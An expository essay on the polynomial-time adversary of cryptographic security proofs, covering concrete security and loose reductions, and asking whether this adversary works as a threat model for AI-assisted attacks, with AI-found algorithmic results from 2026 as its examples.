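# The polynomial-time adversary of cryptography as a threat model for AI-enabled cyberattacks

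## What does a cryptographic security proof say about the attacker?

Since the early 1980s, cryptographers have used security proofs to support many of their methods for keeping information secret or intact. A security proof is a mathematical argument that attackers of a stated kind will fail against a scheme, provided that some well-studied computational problem is as hard as it looks. In most of these proofs, the attacker is a polynomial-time adversary, an algorithm that may use randomness and whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a number the scheme's designer controls, often the key length.

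A threat model describes who might attack a system, how, and why. The polynomial-time adversary is an unusually precise threat model, which makes it appealing for the newer task of judging how much easier an AI model makes it to attack real systems. Whether it suits that task depends on what security proofs assume about the attacker and why cryptographers chose those assumptions.

### From unlimited enemies to limited ones

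The first mathematical theory of secrecy put no limit on the attacker's computing at all. In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, gave the enemy unlimited time and manpower and asked which ciphers could still keep a secret. His standard was perfect secrecy. Before interception the enemy holds some probability P(M) for each possible message M. After intercepting the ciphertext E, the enemy holds a revised probability P(M | E). A cipher has perfect secrecy if

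P(M | E) = P(M) for every message M and every ciphertext E,

so that the interception teaches nothing. Two people who will only ever send "yes" or "no" can achieve this with one secret coin toss made in advance. On heads, 0 stands for yes and 1 for no; on tails, the reverse. An eavesdropper who sees a 0 is exactly as uncertain as before.

However, Shannon proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Every message must be able to produce the intercepted ciphertext, or the enemy could rule some messages out. Each message must do so under a different key, because if one key encrypted two messages to the same ciphertext, the receiver could not tell them apart. A long correspondence therefore needs an equally long key, which the two parties must share in secret beforehand.

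With a shorter key, an enemy with unlimited computing power eventually wins. Shannon's example was simple substitution, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another according to a secret table. After about 30 letters of enciphered English, generally only one table turns the text back into sensible English, and an enemy who can try every table will find it. There are 26! tables, a number with 27 digits, and a machine testing one every microsecond would need trillions of years to try them all. But the number of possible keys determines only how long this exhaustive search takes, and people solve these ciphers with a pencil by using faster methods. By Shannon's estimate, counting how often each letter appears in a 200-letter ciphertext is enough to rule out all but about one in a trillion of the tables.

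Shannon concluded that a designer must be sure that "no method whatever will break the system easily", and he saw two ways to be sure of this. The designer could study the possible methods of attack in terms general enough to cover them all, or build the cipher so that breaking it requires solving a problem already known to be laborious, such as a large system of complicated equations. He measured the labour in man hours, and he thought the ideas were too hard to define precisely enough to prove theorems about them.

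Shannon also assumed that the enemy knows the system and lacks only the key. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published it in 1883. Shannon defended it as pessimistic and therefore safe, and as realistic in the long run because a designer should expect the details of any system to leak eventually. Modern definitions still give the adversary a full description of the scheme, so secrecy depends entirely on a randomly drawn key.

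The mathematician John Nash went further than Shannon by arguing, in letters to the US National Security Agency in 1955, that a short key could still give security in practice if the computation that recovers it were long enough (Rosulek, *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations*). He proposed sorting ciphers by how that computation grows with the length of the key, from a small power of the length for weak ciphers to exponential growth for the best ones. The letters stayed classified until 2012.

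The theorems come from *Probabilistic Encryption*, in which Goldwasser and Micali (1984) raised two objections to the public-key encryption of the day. That encryption relied on functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Such a function may be hard to reverse on random inputs but easy to reverse on the messages people actually send, such as English sentences. It may also reveal part of a message even when the whole message is hard to recover. For example, Lipton had pointed out that in one scheme for playing poker by telephone, a player could easily compute one bit of information about cards that should have stayed hidden.

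Their replacement standard, semantic security, requires that whatever an adversary can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext, it could also have computed efficiently without the ciphertext. They defined this precisely by comparing two guessing games. In the first, a message is drawn at random and the adversary must guess some feature of it without seeing the ciphertext, so its best strategy is to name the most likely value. In the second, the adversary receives the ciphertext and also chooses which feature to guess, which makes the standard harder for the scheme's designer to meet. The scheme is semantically secure if an adversary with polynomially bounded resources does no better in the second game than in the first, apart from a margin too small to matter. Goldwasser and Micali described the result as a polynomially bounded version of Shannon's perfect secrecy. Limiting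 the adversary's computation allows a short key where perfect secrecy would require a long one.

They also built a scheme that meets the standard if an assumption from number theory holds. The receiver publishes a large number n, the product of two secret primes, along with a number y that is not a square modulo n, meaning that no square number leaves the same remainder as y when divided by n. The sender encrypts a 0 as a random square modulo n and a 1 as a random square multiplied by y. The receiver, who knows the primes, can tell the two apart quickly. Nobody has found an efficient way to do this without the primes, and the quadratic residuosity assumption is that none exists. Following Shannon's second route, Goldwasser and Micali proved that any efficient attack on the encryption would yield an efficient method for telling squares from non-squares.

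### The vocabulary of a security game

In these definitions, an adversary is an algorithm that takes inputs, may make random choices, and produces an output. Goldwasser and Micali modelled it as a collection of logic circuits, one for each key length, while most textbooks now use a single randomised program.

The security parameter, usually written λ, is the number that the designer raises to make a scheme harder to break. Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, compare it to a dial: a higher setting buys resistance to stronger adversaries and costs longer keys and slower encryption. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if there are constants c and d such that

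running time ≤ λ^c + d for every λ.

The exponent c stays fixed as λ grows. If an attack takes λ³ steps, doubling λ from 128 to 256 raises the number of steps from about 2 million to about 17 million, a factor of eight. An attack that tries every key takes up to 2^λ steps, and the same doubling multiplies that maximum by 2^128, roughly 3 followed by 38 zeros. The gap between the two attacks grows without limit as λ increases.

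Honest users and attackers are both limited to polynomial time, but Goldreich (2019) points out in *On the Foundations of Cryptography* that the honest user's polynomial is fixed in advance and usually small, because encryption has to be fast, whereas the attacker's can be arbitrarily large. A scheme therefore has to resist attacks that take time λ³, λ^30 or λ^3000. He adds that the choice of polynomials is a convention, and that the same theory works with other limits that grow faster. Concrete security deals with how much computing time a given limit allows at a specific key size.

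Limiting time is not enough, because a cheap attack can always get lucky. An adversary that makes one blind guess at a λ-bit key succeeds with probability 1/2^λ, and no design can stop it. So the definitions disregard success probabilities that are negligible. A function f is negligible if it eventually drops below one over any polynomial:

for every c > 0 there is a λ₀ such that f(λ) < 1/λ^c for all λ ≥ λ₀.

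The function 1/2^λ passes this test, but 1/λ^5 shrinks towards zero too slowly to pass. The threshold is set this way because a polynomial-time adversary can repeat an attack a polynomial number of times, which multiplies its chance of success by at most that polynomial. If the chance is negligible for one attempt, it remains negligible after all of them. In Rosulek's example, an attacker makes λ^42 guesses at the key, which is a polynomial number, and has a negligible chance of success of at most λ^42/2^λ.

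The last pieces describe the contest itself. A security game is a precise interaction between the adversary and a second algorithm, the challenger, which holds the secrets and enforces the rules. An oracle is an interface that the adversary may query during the game: it submits an input and receives the answer, with no view of how the answer came about. In many games the challenger tosses a secret coin b, worth 0 or 1, and the adversary ends by outputting a guess b′. Blind guessing is right half the time, so the adversary's advantage is its distance from one half:

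Adv(A) = |Pr[b′ = b] − 1/2|.

Some games instead place the adversary in one of two worlds. Its advantage is then the difference between its probabilities of outputting 1 in the first world and in the second. Boneh and Shoup show that this measure of advantage is always twice the previous one.

### One game, round by round

The standard test for encryption with a shared secret key is a game called indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker can have messages of its choice encrypted. Real attackers can sometimes do this. For example, if a user's computer automatically encrypts and stores incoming mail, an attacker can choose a plaintext by emailing the user, and can see the matching ciphertext if it can read the stored files.

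1. The challenger draws a secret key k at random, with λ setting its length. The adversary knows the encryption algorithm and λ, but not k.
2. The adversary sends messages to an encryption oracle, one at a time, and receives the encryption of each under k. It may choose each message in the light of the earlier answers.
3. When it is ready, the adversary sends the challenger two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. They must match in length because encryption does not normally hide how long a message is.
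4. The challenger tosses a fair coin b, encrypts m₀ if b = 0 and m₁ if b = 1, and returns the result, the challenge ciphertext.
5. The adversary may go back to the encryption oracle for as long as its time lasts. It may even submit m₀ and m₁ themselves.
6. The adversary outputs b′ and wins if b′ = b.

A scheme is secure in this sense if every polynomial-time adversary has negligible advantage.

The rules give the adversary enough power to defeat any scheme that always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext. The adversary submits m₀ to the oracle in step 2 and compares the result with the challenge ciphertext in step 4. If they match, b = 0; otherwise, b = 1. The adversary wins every time, so its advantage is 1/2, the largest possible. A scheme that passes the test must therefore use randomness when encrypting, as Goldwasser and Micali's did, so that one message has many possible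 ciphertexts.

Any leak about the message would be enough to win this game, even if the adversary could not recover a key or read a file. Suppose an efficient algorithm could work out from a ciphertext only whether the message contained an odd or an even number of 1s. An adversary could then choose an m₀ with an odd number and an m₁ with an even number, run the algorithm on the challenge ciphertext, and name b correctly. A scheme that withstands every polynomial-time adversary in this game therefore hides that feature, and by similar arguments it hides every other feature that an efficient algorithm could read off. Goldwasser and Micali proved a theorem of this kind for public-key encryption, showing that a scheme is semantically secure if no efficient adversary can find two messages whose encryptions it can tell apart.

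### A reduction, step by step

Cryptographers can't test a scheme against every adversary, so they use a reduction, which is a proof that any successful attack on the scheme can be converted into a solution to a problem they assume to be hard.

The building block is a pseudorandom function, F(k, x), which takes a secret key k and an input x and returns a string of bits that looks random to anyone without the key. Its own security game has two worlds. In the first, the challenger draws k at random and answers each query x with F(k, x). In the second, it answers from a random function, returning a fresh random string for each new input and the same string again if the input recurs. Bellare and Rogaway warn that the phrase "random function" misleads people, because the randomness lies in how the function was picked, not in the function itself. The adversary must tell which world it is in, and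 F is pseudorandom if every polynomial-time adversary has negligible advantage at this game.

From F one can build an encryption scheme in a line. To encrypt a message m, the sender draws a fresh random string r of λ bits, computes F(k, r), and sends the pair

(r, F(k, r) ⊕ m).

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Applying ⊕ twice with the same string returns the original, so a receiver who knows k can recover m by computing F(k, r) from the r in the ciphertext and applying ⊕ again.

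Suppose an adversary A wins the chosen-plaintext game against this scheme. The reduction uses A to build a second algorithm, D, that attacks F. D queries an oracle that computes either F with a secret key or a random function, and has to determine which. D does this by running A and acting as A's challenger.

1. When A asks for the encryption of a message m, D draws a random r, sends r to its own oracle, receives a string z, and hands A the pair (r, z ⊕ m).
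2. When A submits m₀ and m₁, D tosses a coin b, draws a random string s, sends s to its oracle, receives a string w, and hands A the pair (s, w ⊕ m_b), where m_b is the message that the coin picked.
3. If A asks for further encryptions, D answers as in step 1.
4. When A outputs its guess b′, D checks it against b. If A was right, D outputs 1, meaning "this oracle is F". If A was wrong, D outputs 0, meaning "this oracle is random".

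In the first case, the oracle is F. Everything A receives then has the same form as in a real chosen-plaintext game, so A wins with its usual probability. If A normally wins 60% of the time, D outputs 1 with probability 0.6.

In the other world the oracle is a random function. The string w that covers the challenge message is then a fresh random string, unless s equals one of the strings r that D drew while answering A's other queries. A fresh random string hides the message perfectly, just as the coin toss hid "yes" and "no" in Shannon's example, so A is right half the time. If A makes q encryption queries, the probability of a match is at most q/2^λ. So D outputs 1 with probability at most 1/2 + q/2^λ.

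The difference between the worlds is D's advantage against F. Rearranged, the comparison gives

Adv(A against the scheme) ≤ Adv(D against F) + q/2^λ.

With λ = 128 and q = 2^40, about a trillion encryptions, the last term is 2^−88, or about 3 in 10^27. So if A wins 60% of the time, D tells F from a random function with an advantage of almost exactly 0.1. D needs little more computation than A. It runs A once, and for each query A makes, it adds one random draw, one query to its own oracle and one ⊕. D therefore runs in polynomial time if A does.

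D only gives A inputs in the expected form and reads its outputs, so the calculation holds however A produces them. A could use statistics, algebra, a table of stored numbers or a trained neural network.

### What the theorem covers

The result is that if F is pseudorandom, then for every polynomial-time adversary A there is a negligible function ε such that Adv(A) ≤ ε(λ). Because ε is chosen after A, it may differ between adversaries. A stronger adversary may therefore have a larger advantage at a given key length, but each adversary's advantage shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as λ grows. Equivalently, anyone who exhibits a polynomial-time adversary with more than negligible advantage against the encryption has shown that F is not pseudorandom.

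The "if" is a hardness assumption, and it is unproved. Goldreich explains that such an assumption is unavoidable because almost all of modern cryptography depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard, on average, to reverse. A proof that they exist would also prove that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, and the existence of one-way functions seems even harder to prove. Goldreich justifies the assumption by the combined belief of hundreds or thousands of researchers. A reduction is still better than simply assuming that each new scheme is secure, because it replaces a complicated, untried assumption about the scheme with a simpler one that many more people have tried and failed to break. If somebody refutes the simpler assumption, with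 or without the help of an AI model, the implication remains true but no longer gives any reason to trust the scheme.

Some proofs also idealise hash functions, which are public procedures that condense data into short fingerprints. In this random oracle model, every party, including the adversary, can query a truly random function that stands in for the real hash function. A proof in this model covers every adversary that uses the hash function only by submitting inputs and reading outputs. It is only a heuristic argument for security against adversaries that exploit how the actual function works.

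The most important words in the theorem are "every polynomial-time adversary". Goldreich insists on them because the attacker acts after the designer has finished and will look for approaches the designer did not foresee. The only assumptions the designer can justify are therefore about the attacker's computational abilities, not its strategy.

Rosulek gives a small example of the difference between defeating one attacker and defeating all of them. Two programs respond to guesses. For each guess, the first draws a secret random string of λ bits and reports whether the guess matched; the second always reports a miss. An obvious way to tell them apart is to submit the same guess q times and watch for a hit. That attacker's advantage is at most q/2^λ, which is negligible, but this calculation doesn't cover cleverer attackers. The general proof doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy. The two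 programs behave identically until a guess hits, and each guess hits with probability 1/2^λ however the attacker chose it. So q/2^λ bounds the advantage of any attacker that makes q guesses, including those nobody has thought of. The reduction for encryption is general for the same reason, since it never refers to what A does internally.

The definition therefore already includes AI models, although it predates them by decades. An attack program written by a model is an algorithm, and the theorem applies regardless of who or what wrote it. Running a trained neural network consists of arithmetic on stored numbers, with random draws where the network samples its output, so the model is itself a randomised algorithm. The same is true of an agent that writes code, runs it, reads the results and tries again, as long as the whole loop stays within polynomial time. The theorem covers all polynomial-time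 algorithms, whether or not anyone has written them down. While the hardness assumption holds, no polynomial-time program wins the game with more than negligible advantage, so neither people nor machines can find one by searching.

For the chosen-plaintext game, the definition fixes these features of the attacker:

| Feature | What the definition fixes |
|---|---|
| Unit of cost | Steps of computation, as a function of the security parameter |
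| Queries allowed | Encryptions of any messages the adversary chooses, up to a polynomial number |
| Goal | To guess which of two chosen messages the challenger encrypted |
| Source of secrets | A key and a coin toss that the challenger draws at random |
| Number of targets | One key |

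## Does polynomial time tell us what an attack costs?

A theorem about every polynomial-time adversary concerns asymptotic security, which describes how attackers fare as the security parameter λ grows without limit. It does not specify the resources needed to attack any particular system.

Whether an advantage is negligible depends only on its eventual behaviour as λ grows. For example, an advantage that equals 1/2 for every λ below 10,000 and 1/2^λ from then on is negligible. An adversary with this advantage would win the chosen-plaintext game every time against a 128-bit or a 256-bit key, and the theorem would still be true.

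The limit on running time is just as loose at a fixed size. At λ = 128, a polynomial attack that takes λ^30 steps needs 2^210 steps, which no computer will ever perform, while an exponential attack that takes 2^(λ/4) steps needs 2^32, which a laptop can perform in a few seconds. The exponential attack takes fewer steps until λ passes about 1,230.

Many targets have no security parameter λ. AES, the cipher that protects most encrypted traffic, comes in only three key lengths, and a company network or a web browser has nothing comparable to adjust. Any attack on a fixed target takes a fixed number of steps, and a constant is a polynomial. Trying all 2^128 keys of AES-128 therefore takes constant time, and so does typing in a stolen password. An AI-assisted attack on a particular company always runs in polynomial time, so anyone assessing it needs to know how many steps it takes.

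### Putting the numbers back

Cryptographers also wanted to know the constant factors that polynomial time leaves out. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai, Jokipii and Rogaway, 1997) drops the security parameter and states the attacker's resources and advantage as numbers. An encryption scheme is (t, q, μ, ε)-secure if every adversary that runs for at most t steps, and makes at most q encryption queries totalling at most μ bits, has an advantage of at most ε. This definition, known as concrete security, applies to a single key length.

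The reduction for the encryption scheme built from a pseudorandom function F needs no change, because its bound, Adv(D against F) + q/2^λ, is already stated in explicit quantities. Suppose F is AES with a 128-bit key, and the attacker has time to compute AES 2^80 times and sees 2^40 encryptions.

- No known attack on AES-128 does much better than trying keys, and 2^80 tries find the right one with probability 2^−48.
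- AES never gives the same output for two different inputs, whereas a random function sometimes does. An attacker who watches for repeats over 2^40 queries gains at most about 2^−49.
- The q/2^λ term is again 2^−88.

The total is about 5 in 10^15, a number that a designer can act on.

Concrete bounds also reveal limits that the asymptotic theory hides. Bellare and colleagues proved a bound for cipher block chaining, then the most popular way of encrypting long messages with a block cipher, and gave an attack that nearly matches it. The bound has a term of roughly σ²/2^ℓ, where σ is the number of blocks the user encrypts and ℓ is the block length in bits. Ciphers of the day had 64-bit blocks, so the guarantee runs out at around 2^32 blocks, or 34 gigabytes, under one key. In the asymptotic theory the same term is negligible, which gives the user no reason to change the key.

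Part of the calculation is still a guess. The reduction is proven, but the 2^−48 for AES is only the success rate of the best published attack. The 128-bit security level is also an estimate based on known attacks, and a better attack would lower it. Cryptographers also disagree about how to combine running time and success probability into one number of bits.

### What a loose reduction costs

A reduction can also waste much of the security it starts with. The standard example is a way of signing documents with RSA called full-domain hash. The signer applies a public hash function H to the message m, which gives a number H(m), and then uses a secret key to compute the signature, a number s such that

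s^e = H(m) modulo n,

where n and e are public. Finding such an s without the secret key means solving the RSA problem, which cryptographers assume to be hard.

In 1996 Bellare and Rogaway published a reduction, in the random oracle model, that uses a forger of these signatures to solve the RSA problem, which is to find the e-th root of a given number y modulo n. The reduction runs the forger and answers its hash queries. For one message, chosen at random, it returns y as the hash. For every other message it picks a random number r and returns r^e, so that it can sign the message with r if asked. If the forger forges a signature on the chosen message, that signature is the root of y. If the forger makes q hash queries, the reduction chose the right message with probability about 1/q.

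Dividing by q does no harm asymptotically, because a polynomial fraction of a non-negligible probability is still non-negligible. At a fixed key size, it weakens the guarantee a great deal. The US standards agency NIST estimates that breaking RSA with a 2,048-bit n takes about 2^112 operations. Suppose a forger succeeds every time after 2^60 steps. It can compute hashes on its own machine, so it may have made close to 2^60 hash queries. The reduction then solves the RSA problem in 2^60 steps with probability 2^−60, and has to be run about 2^60 times to expect a success. The total is 2^120 steps, which is slower than known attacks, so this forger could exist without contradicting anything currently believed about RSA.

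The break-even point is a forger that takes 2^56 steps, because 2^56 × 2^56 = 2^112. The proof rules out only forgers faster than that. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine that could search 2^56 keys in about nine days. To get a guarantee of 2^112 from the same proof, the signer would need an RSA problem that takes 2^224 operations to solve. By NIST's estimates, that requires an n of well over 7,680 bits.

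In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007) and a series of later papers, Koblitz and Menezes objected that cryptographers advertised such theorems but ignored the loss when choosing key sizes. Their starkest example was the Blum-Blum-Shub random-number generator. At a size recommended for practical use, its published proof ruled out only attackers that ran for less than one step.

One answer is to find better proofs. Coron showed in 2000 that the loss for full-domain hash depends on the number of signatures the forger sees, rather than on the number of hashes it computes. With 2^30 signatures, that raises the guarantee from 2^56 to about 2^82. Another answer is to design schemes with better proofs. Bellare and Rogaway did this in the same 1996 paper by adding randomness to the hashing, so that almost nothing is lost. Defenders of loose reductions also argue that a gap in the proof need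 not correspond to any attack. Koblitz and Menezes were themselves inclined to agree in the case of full-domain hash.

Sometimes the factor lost in a security proof does correspond to an attack. In *Another Look at Tightness*, Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar (2011) studied message authentication, where two parties use a shared key to detect tampering. The usual proof for many users loses a factor equal to the number of users, and an attacker who will accept any user's key gains that factor. With 80-bit keys and a million users, the search falls from 2^80 steps to 2^60.

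Until someone finds such an attack or a tighter proof, we can't tell which kind of gap it is. This matters more for a threat model now than it did in 2007, because a loose proof gives no assurance against attacks in the gap, and AI models have become good at looking for them.

### A faster attack that costs more

Three results that AI models produced in the autumn of 2026 show how poorly the growth rate of an algorithm's running time can predict the amount of computation it needs in practice. The one that drew the most attention concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers relies on a lattice problem called learning with errors (LWE), in which an attacker must recover secret numbers from many linear equations whose answers contain small random errors.

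Practical schemes group the numbers into blocks. Each block holds n numbers, where n is called the degree, and behaves like a single element of an algebraic system called a ring. The secret consists of k blocks, where k is called the rank. This structure makes keys smaller, but it also gives an attacker something to exploit. NIST's standards ML-KEM, which sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA, which signs messages, both use this structure. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026).

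On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, which its unreleased Claude models had found, for some of these structured problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, as Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, describes it, and Anthropic had briefed several of them two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, ignoring polynomial factors, as

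n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. For any fixed rank this becomes n^O(log n), which is quasi-polynomial: the exponent is no longer a constant, but it grows only as fast as the logarithm of n. Previous attacks took exponential time.

It is tempting to put in the real numbers. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256, and the logarithm of 256 to base 2 is 8. With every hidden constant set to 1, and poly(k) as well, the attack takes

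256^8 = 2^64 steps.

That would be alarming, because people have already done a computation of roughly that length on ordinary machines. In 2017 Stevens and colleagues carried out about 2^63 hash computations to find the first collision in SHA-1, an old hash function.

CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it would need against the smallest parameter sets, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The best previously known attacks need vastly less computation, though still far more than anyone can perform.

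Constants in an exponent can easily produce a gap this size. If the constant hidden by the O in n^O(log n) is 16, the value at n = 256 is 256^(16 × 8), or 2^1024. A rank of 2 would give that 16 if poly(k) were k^4, though the true polynomial may be quite different. Asymptotic notation omits these constants, so n^O(log n) is not enough to calculate the actual value for a given n.

The result does establish how the number of steps would grow with n. An attack taking n^(log n) steps and one taking 2^(n/4) both take 2^64 steps at n = 256. At n = 1,024, the first takes only 2^100 steps, while the second takes 2^256. A designer who increased n to gain security would gain much less than expected against the first attack.

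However, CIRG points out that ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by raising the rank, k, and leaving n at 256. ML-KEM-512, ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024 have ranks of 2, 3 and 4. The exponent of the attack's running time contains poly(k), so each increase in rank multiplies that exponent. After reading the paper, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson stressed on his blog that the attack is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, and that its effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). The new attack reduces the running time from exponential to quasi-polynomial if n goes to infinity, but the known running time is still exponential if k does.

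The textbook definition leads to a third conclusion. Since n^(log n) eventually exceeds every polynomial, the algorithm is not a polynomial-time adversary, quantum or otherwise. Someone who strictly applied the definition "every polynomial-time adversary has negligible advantage" could still call these schemes secure.

Hardly any cryptographer would find that reassuring. Before the paper appeared, Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded from its title that the structured problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. He accepted that the constants made the attack impractical, but added that constants "can be and very often are improved". CIRG also expects improvements soon, but leaves open whether they will reduce the resources needed to break the standards themselves. It recommends that people keep moving to the new standards, at the highest security level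 each application can support, and combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. Ryan advises those already using the new standards to do nothing for now, arguing that a hurried change of keys or ciphers is more likely to expose data than the attack is.

The history of lattice attacks supports Aaronson's point about constants. The main classical method, sieving, takes time 2^(cβ), where β measures the size of the lattice blocks the attacker must handle. *GAUGE* (Gupta and Rana, 2026) recounts that improvements between 2008 and 2016 lowered c from 0.415 to 0.292. At β = 637, the value for ML-KEM-768, this cut the attack time by a factor of about 2^78, though the attack remained exponential. HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, also suffered a large loss of concrete security while attack time stayed exponential. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found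 a symmetry that roughly halves the dimension of the lattice an attacker must search. An evaluator who watched only for attacks that become polynomial-time would have missed both advances and raised the alarm over the one attack that nobody can run.

### An algorithm that never gets to start

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is an even purer case. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying all settings takes about 2^n steps. Better algorithms reduce the base, for example to 1.5, but in 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi conjectured that none could avoid exponential growth by running in time 2^o(n), where the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of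 other problems assume this conjecture.

On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that does escape. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that an internal Claude research model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both algorithms count all the satisfying settings, which is harder than deciding whether one exists, and both companies checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step.

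The running time that OpenAI verified in Lean is a polynomial factor times

2^O(n (log log n)² / √(log n)),

and OpenAI's manuscript proves a slightly better bound with log log n in place of its square, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*. It is worth trying the same naive substitution as before. With the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the better bound overtakes brute force once n passes 2^16, or 65,536 variables, because log log n and √(log n) are both equal to 4 there. Engineers routinely solve SAT problems larger than that, though not by brute force.

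Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated the real threshold from the paper's own parameter choices the day after the announcement. The algorithm that achieves the better bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The simpler version in the main text is an exhaustive search below 2^(10^10) variables. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's analysis puts the crossover for its own algorithm above 10^10000 variables. The observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write down a puzzle on which either company's algorithm would help. Szeider concludes that the hypothesis behind a whole class of lower bounds is false, but that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every possible solution on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

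Finding the algorithm took little compute, at least counting only the 14 million tokens of the successful run, but it is impossible to gain any advantage by running it. The compute needed to find an attack and the compute needed to run it can differ this much in either direction. Polynomial time describes only the compute needed to run the attack, and only asymptotically.

*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) uses the theorem behind OpenAI's algorithm to derive an attack on some versions of structured LWE. ChatGPT wrote this exposition with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. The attack needs no quantum computer and runs in subexponential time for suitable secrets and errors. The exposition gives no key size at which it beats conventional attacks, because the cutoffs are astronomical.

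### Shaving an exponent

The refutation of two hypotheses about everyday algorithms suggests that hidden constants are not the only problem, and that a running time can be uninformative even when its constants are stated. The lattice and 3-SAT results leave that question open.

The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis held that no algorithm could lower the exponent 2. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the length of the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points. The textbook method takes about n³ steps, and the corresponding hypothesis held that no algorithm could lower the exponent 3. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026) lowered these exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by simplifying and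 strengthening a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced.

Going from n² to n^1.9992 divides the number of steps by n^0.0008, and going from n³ to n^2.9995 divides it by n^0.0005. If the new algorithms had no extra overhead, the savings would be as follows.

| Size of input, n | Steps saved, 3SUM | Steps saved, shortest paths |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 10^9 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
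| 10^12 | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 2^128 | 6.9% | 4.3% |

For a billion numbers, the simple 3SUM method takes 10^18 steps, or about 32 years on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. The new exponent would cut that by six months. It would halve the work only if the input contained at least 2^1250 numbers, a count with 377 digits.

At any practical size, the improvement that refuted the hypothesis is much smaller than an earlier one that did not refute it. In 2014 Ryan Williams found a method for shortest paths that divides n³ by a factor of 2^Ω(√(log n)). That factor grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, so the method did not contradict the hypothesis. With constants again set to 1, Williams's factor is about 22 for a million points, while the new exponent gives a factor of 1.007. The new method would be faster than Williams's only when n passed 2^4,000,000.

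In most cryptography the exponent does not matter, because an attack that runs in time n² or n³ already breaks the scheme. The exception is fine-grained cryptography, where security depends entirely on the exponent. Its designers require only that an attack take a somewhat larger power of n than honest use does, which lets them rely on much weaker assumptions.

Ball, Rosen, Sabin and Vasudevan (2017), in *Average-Case Fine-Grained Hardness*, used the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses in this way, along with a third hypothesis about a problem called orthogonal vectors. They used each hypothesis to derive problems that are hard on typical inputs, then used those problems to build proofs of work, which are puzzles whose solutions show that a computer has done a certain amount of computation. The hypotheses behind the 3SUM and shortest-paths versions have now been refuted. The orthogonal vectors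 hypothesis may still be true, but the main reason for believing it was a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted three weeks later. Other constructions use related assumptions that these results do not directly refute. For example, LaVigne, Lincoln and Vassilevska Williams (2019) based a key exchange on the difficulty of finding a group of points in a network such that the weights of the connections between them sum to zero.

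Here the asymptotic and concrete results conflict, even though the algorithm is polynomial on both sides and the attacker's advantage is real. The security theorem for the 3SUM proof of work no longer holds, but cheating on a puzzle built from a million numbers would save at most about 1% of the effort.

### Pricing the attacker's machine

Concrete security replaces a growth rate with a number of steps, but the same number of steps can cost more on one machine than on another. A search can be spread over millions of cheap chips if it needs almost no memory, but not if it needs an enormous shared memory, even when the number of steps is the same. In 2004, Wiener proposed measuring the full cost of an attack as the number of hardware components multiplied by the time the attack occupies them. NIST instead sorted its quantum-resistant standards into categories by comparing how hard they are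 to break with how hard known tasks are. For instance, a Category 1 scheme should be at least as hard to break as AES-128 is by trying keys.

Gupta and Rana generalise this in a framework that they published in September 2026. They begin with a list of the attacker's resources. By default it contains time, classical memory, logical qubits (the error-corrected units of a quantum computer), the depth and width of a quantum circuit, and the number of parallel instances. An adversary cost model is then a pair,

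κ = (machine class, price vector c).

The machine class fixes which attacks are possible at all, for example only those that run on ordinary computers. The price vector gives each resource a price relative to time, whose own price is 1. If an attack uses 2^x₁ units of the first resource, 2^x₂ of the second and so on, its cost in bits is

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … ,

and the security of a scheme under κ is the cost of the cheapest known attack that the machine class allows. A scheme no longer has one security level. It has a profile, with a separate value for every cost model.

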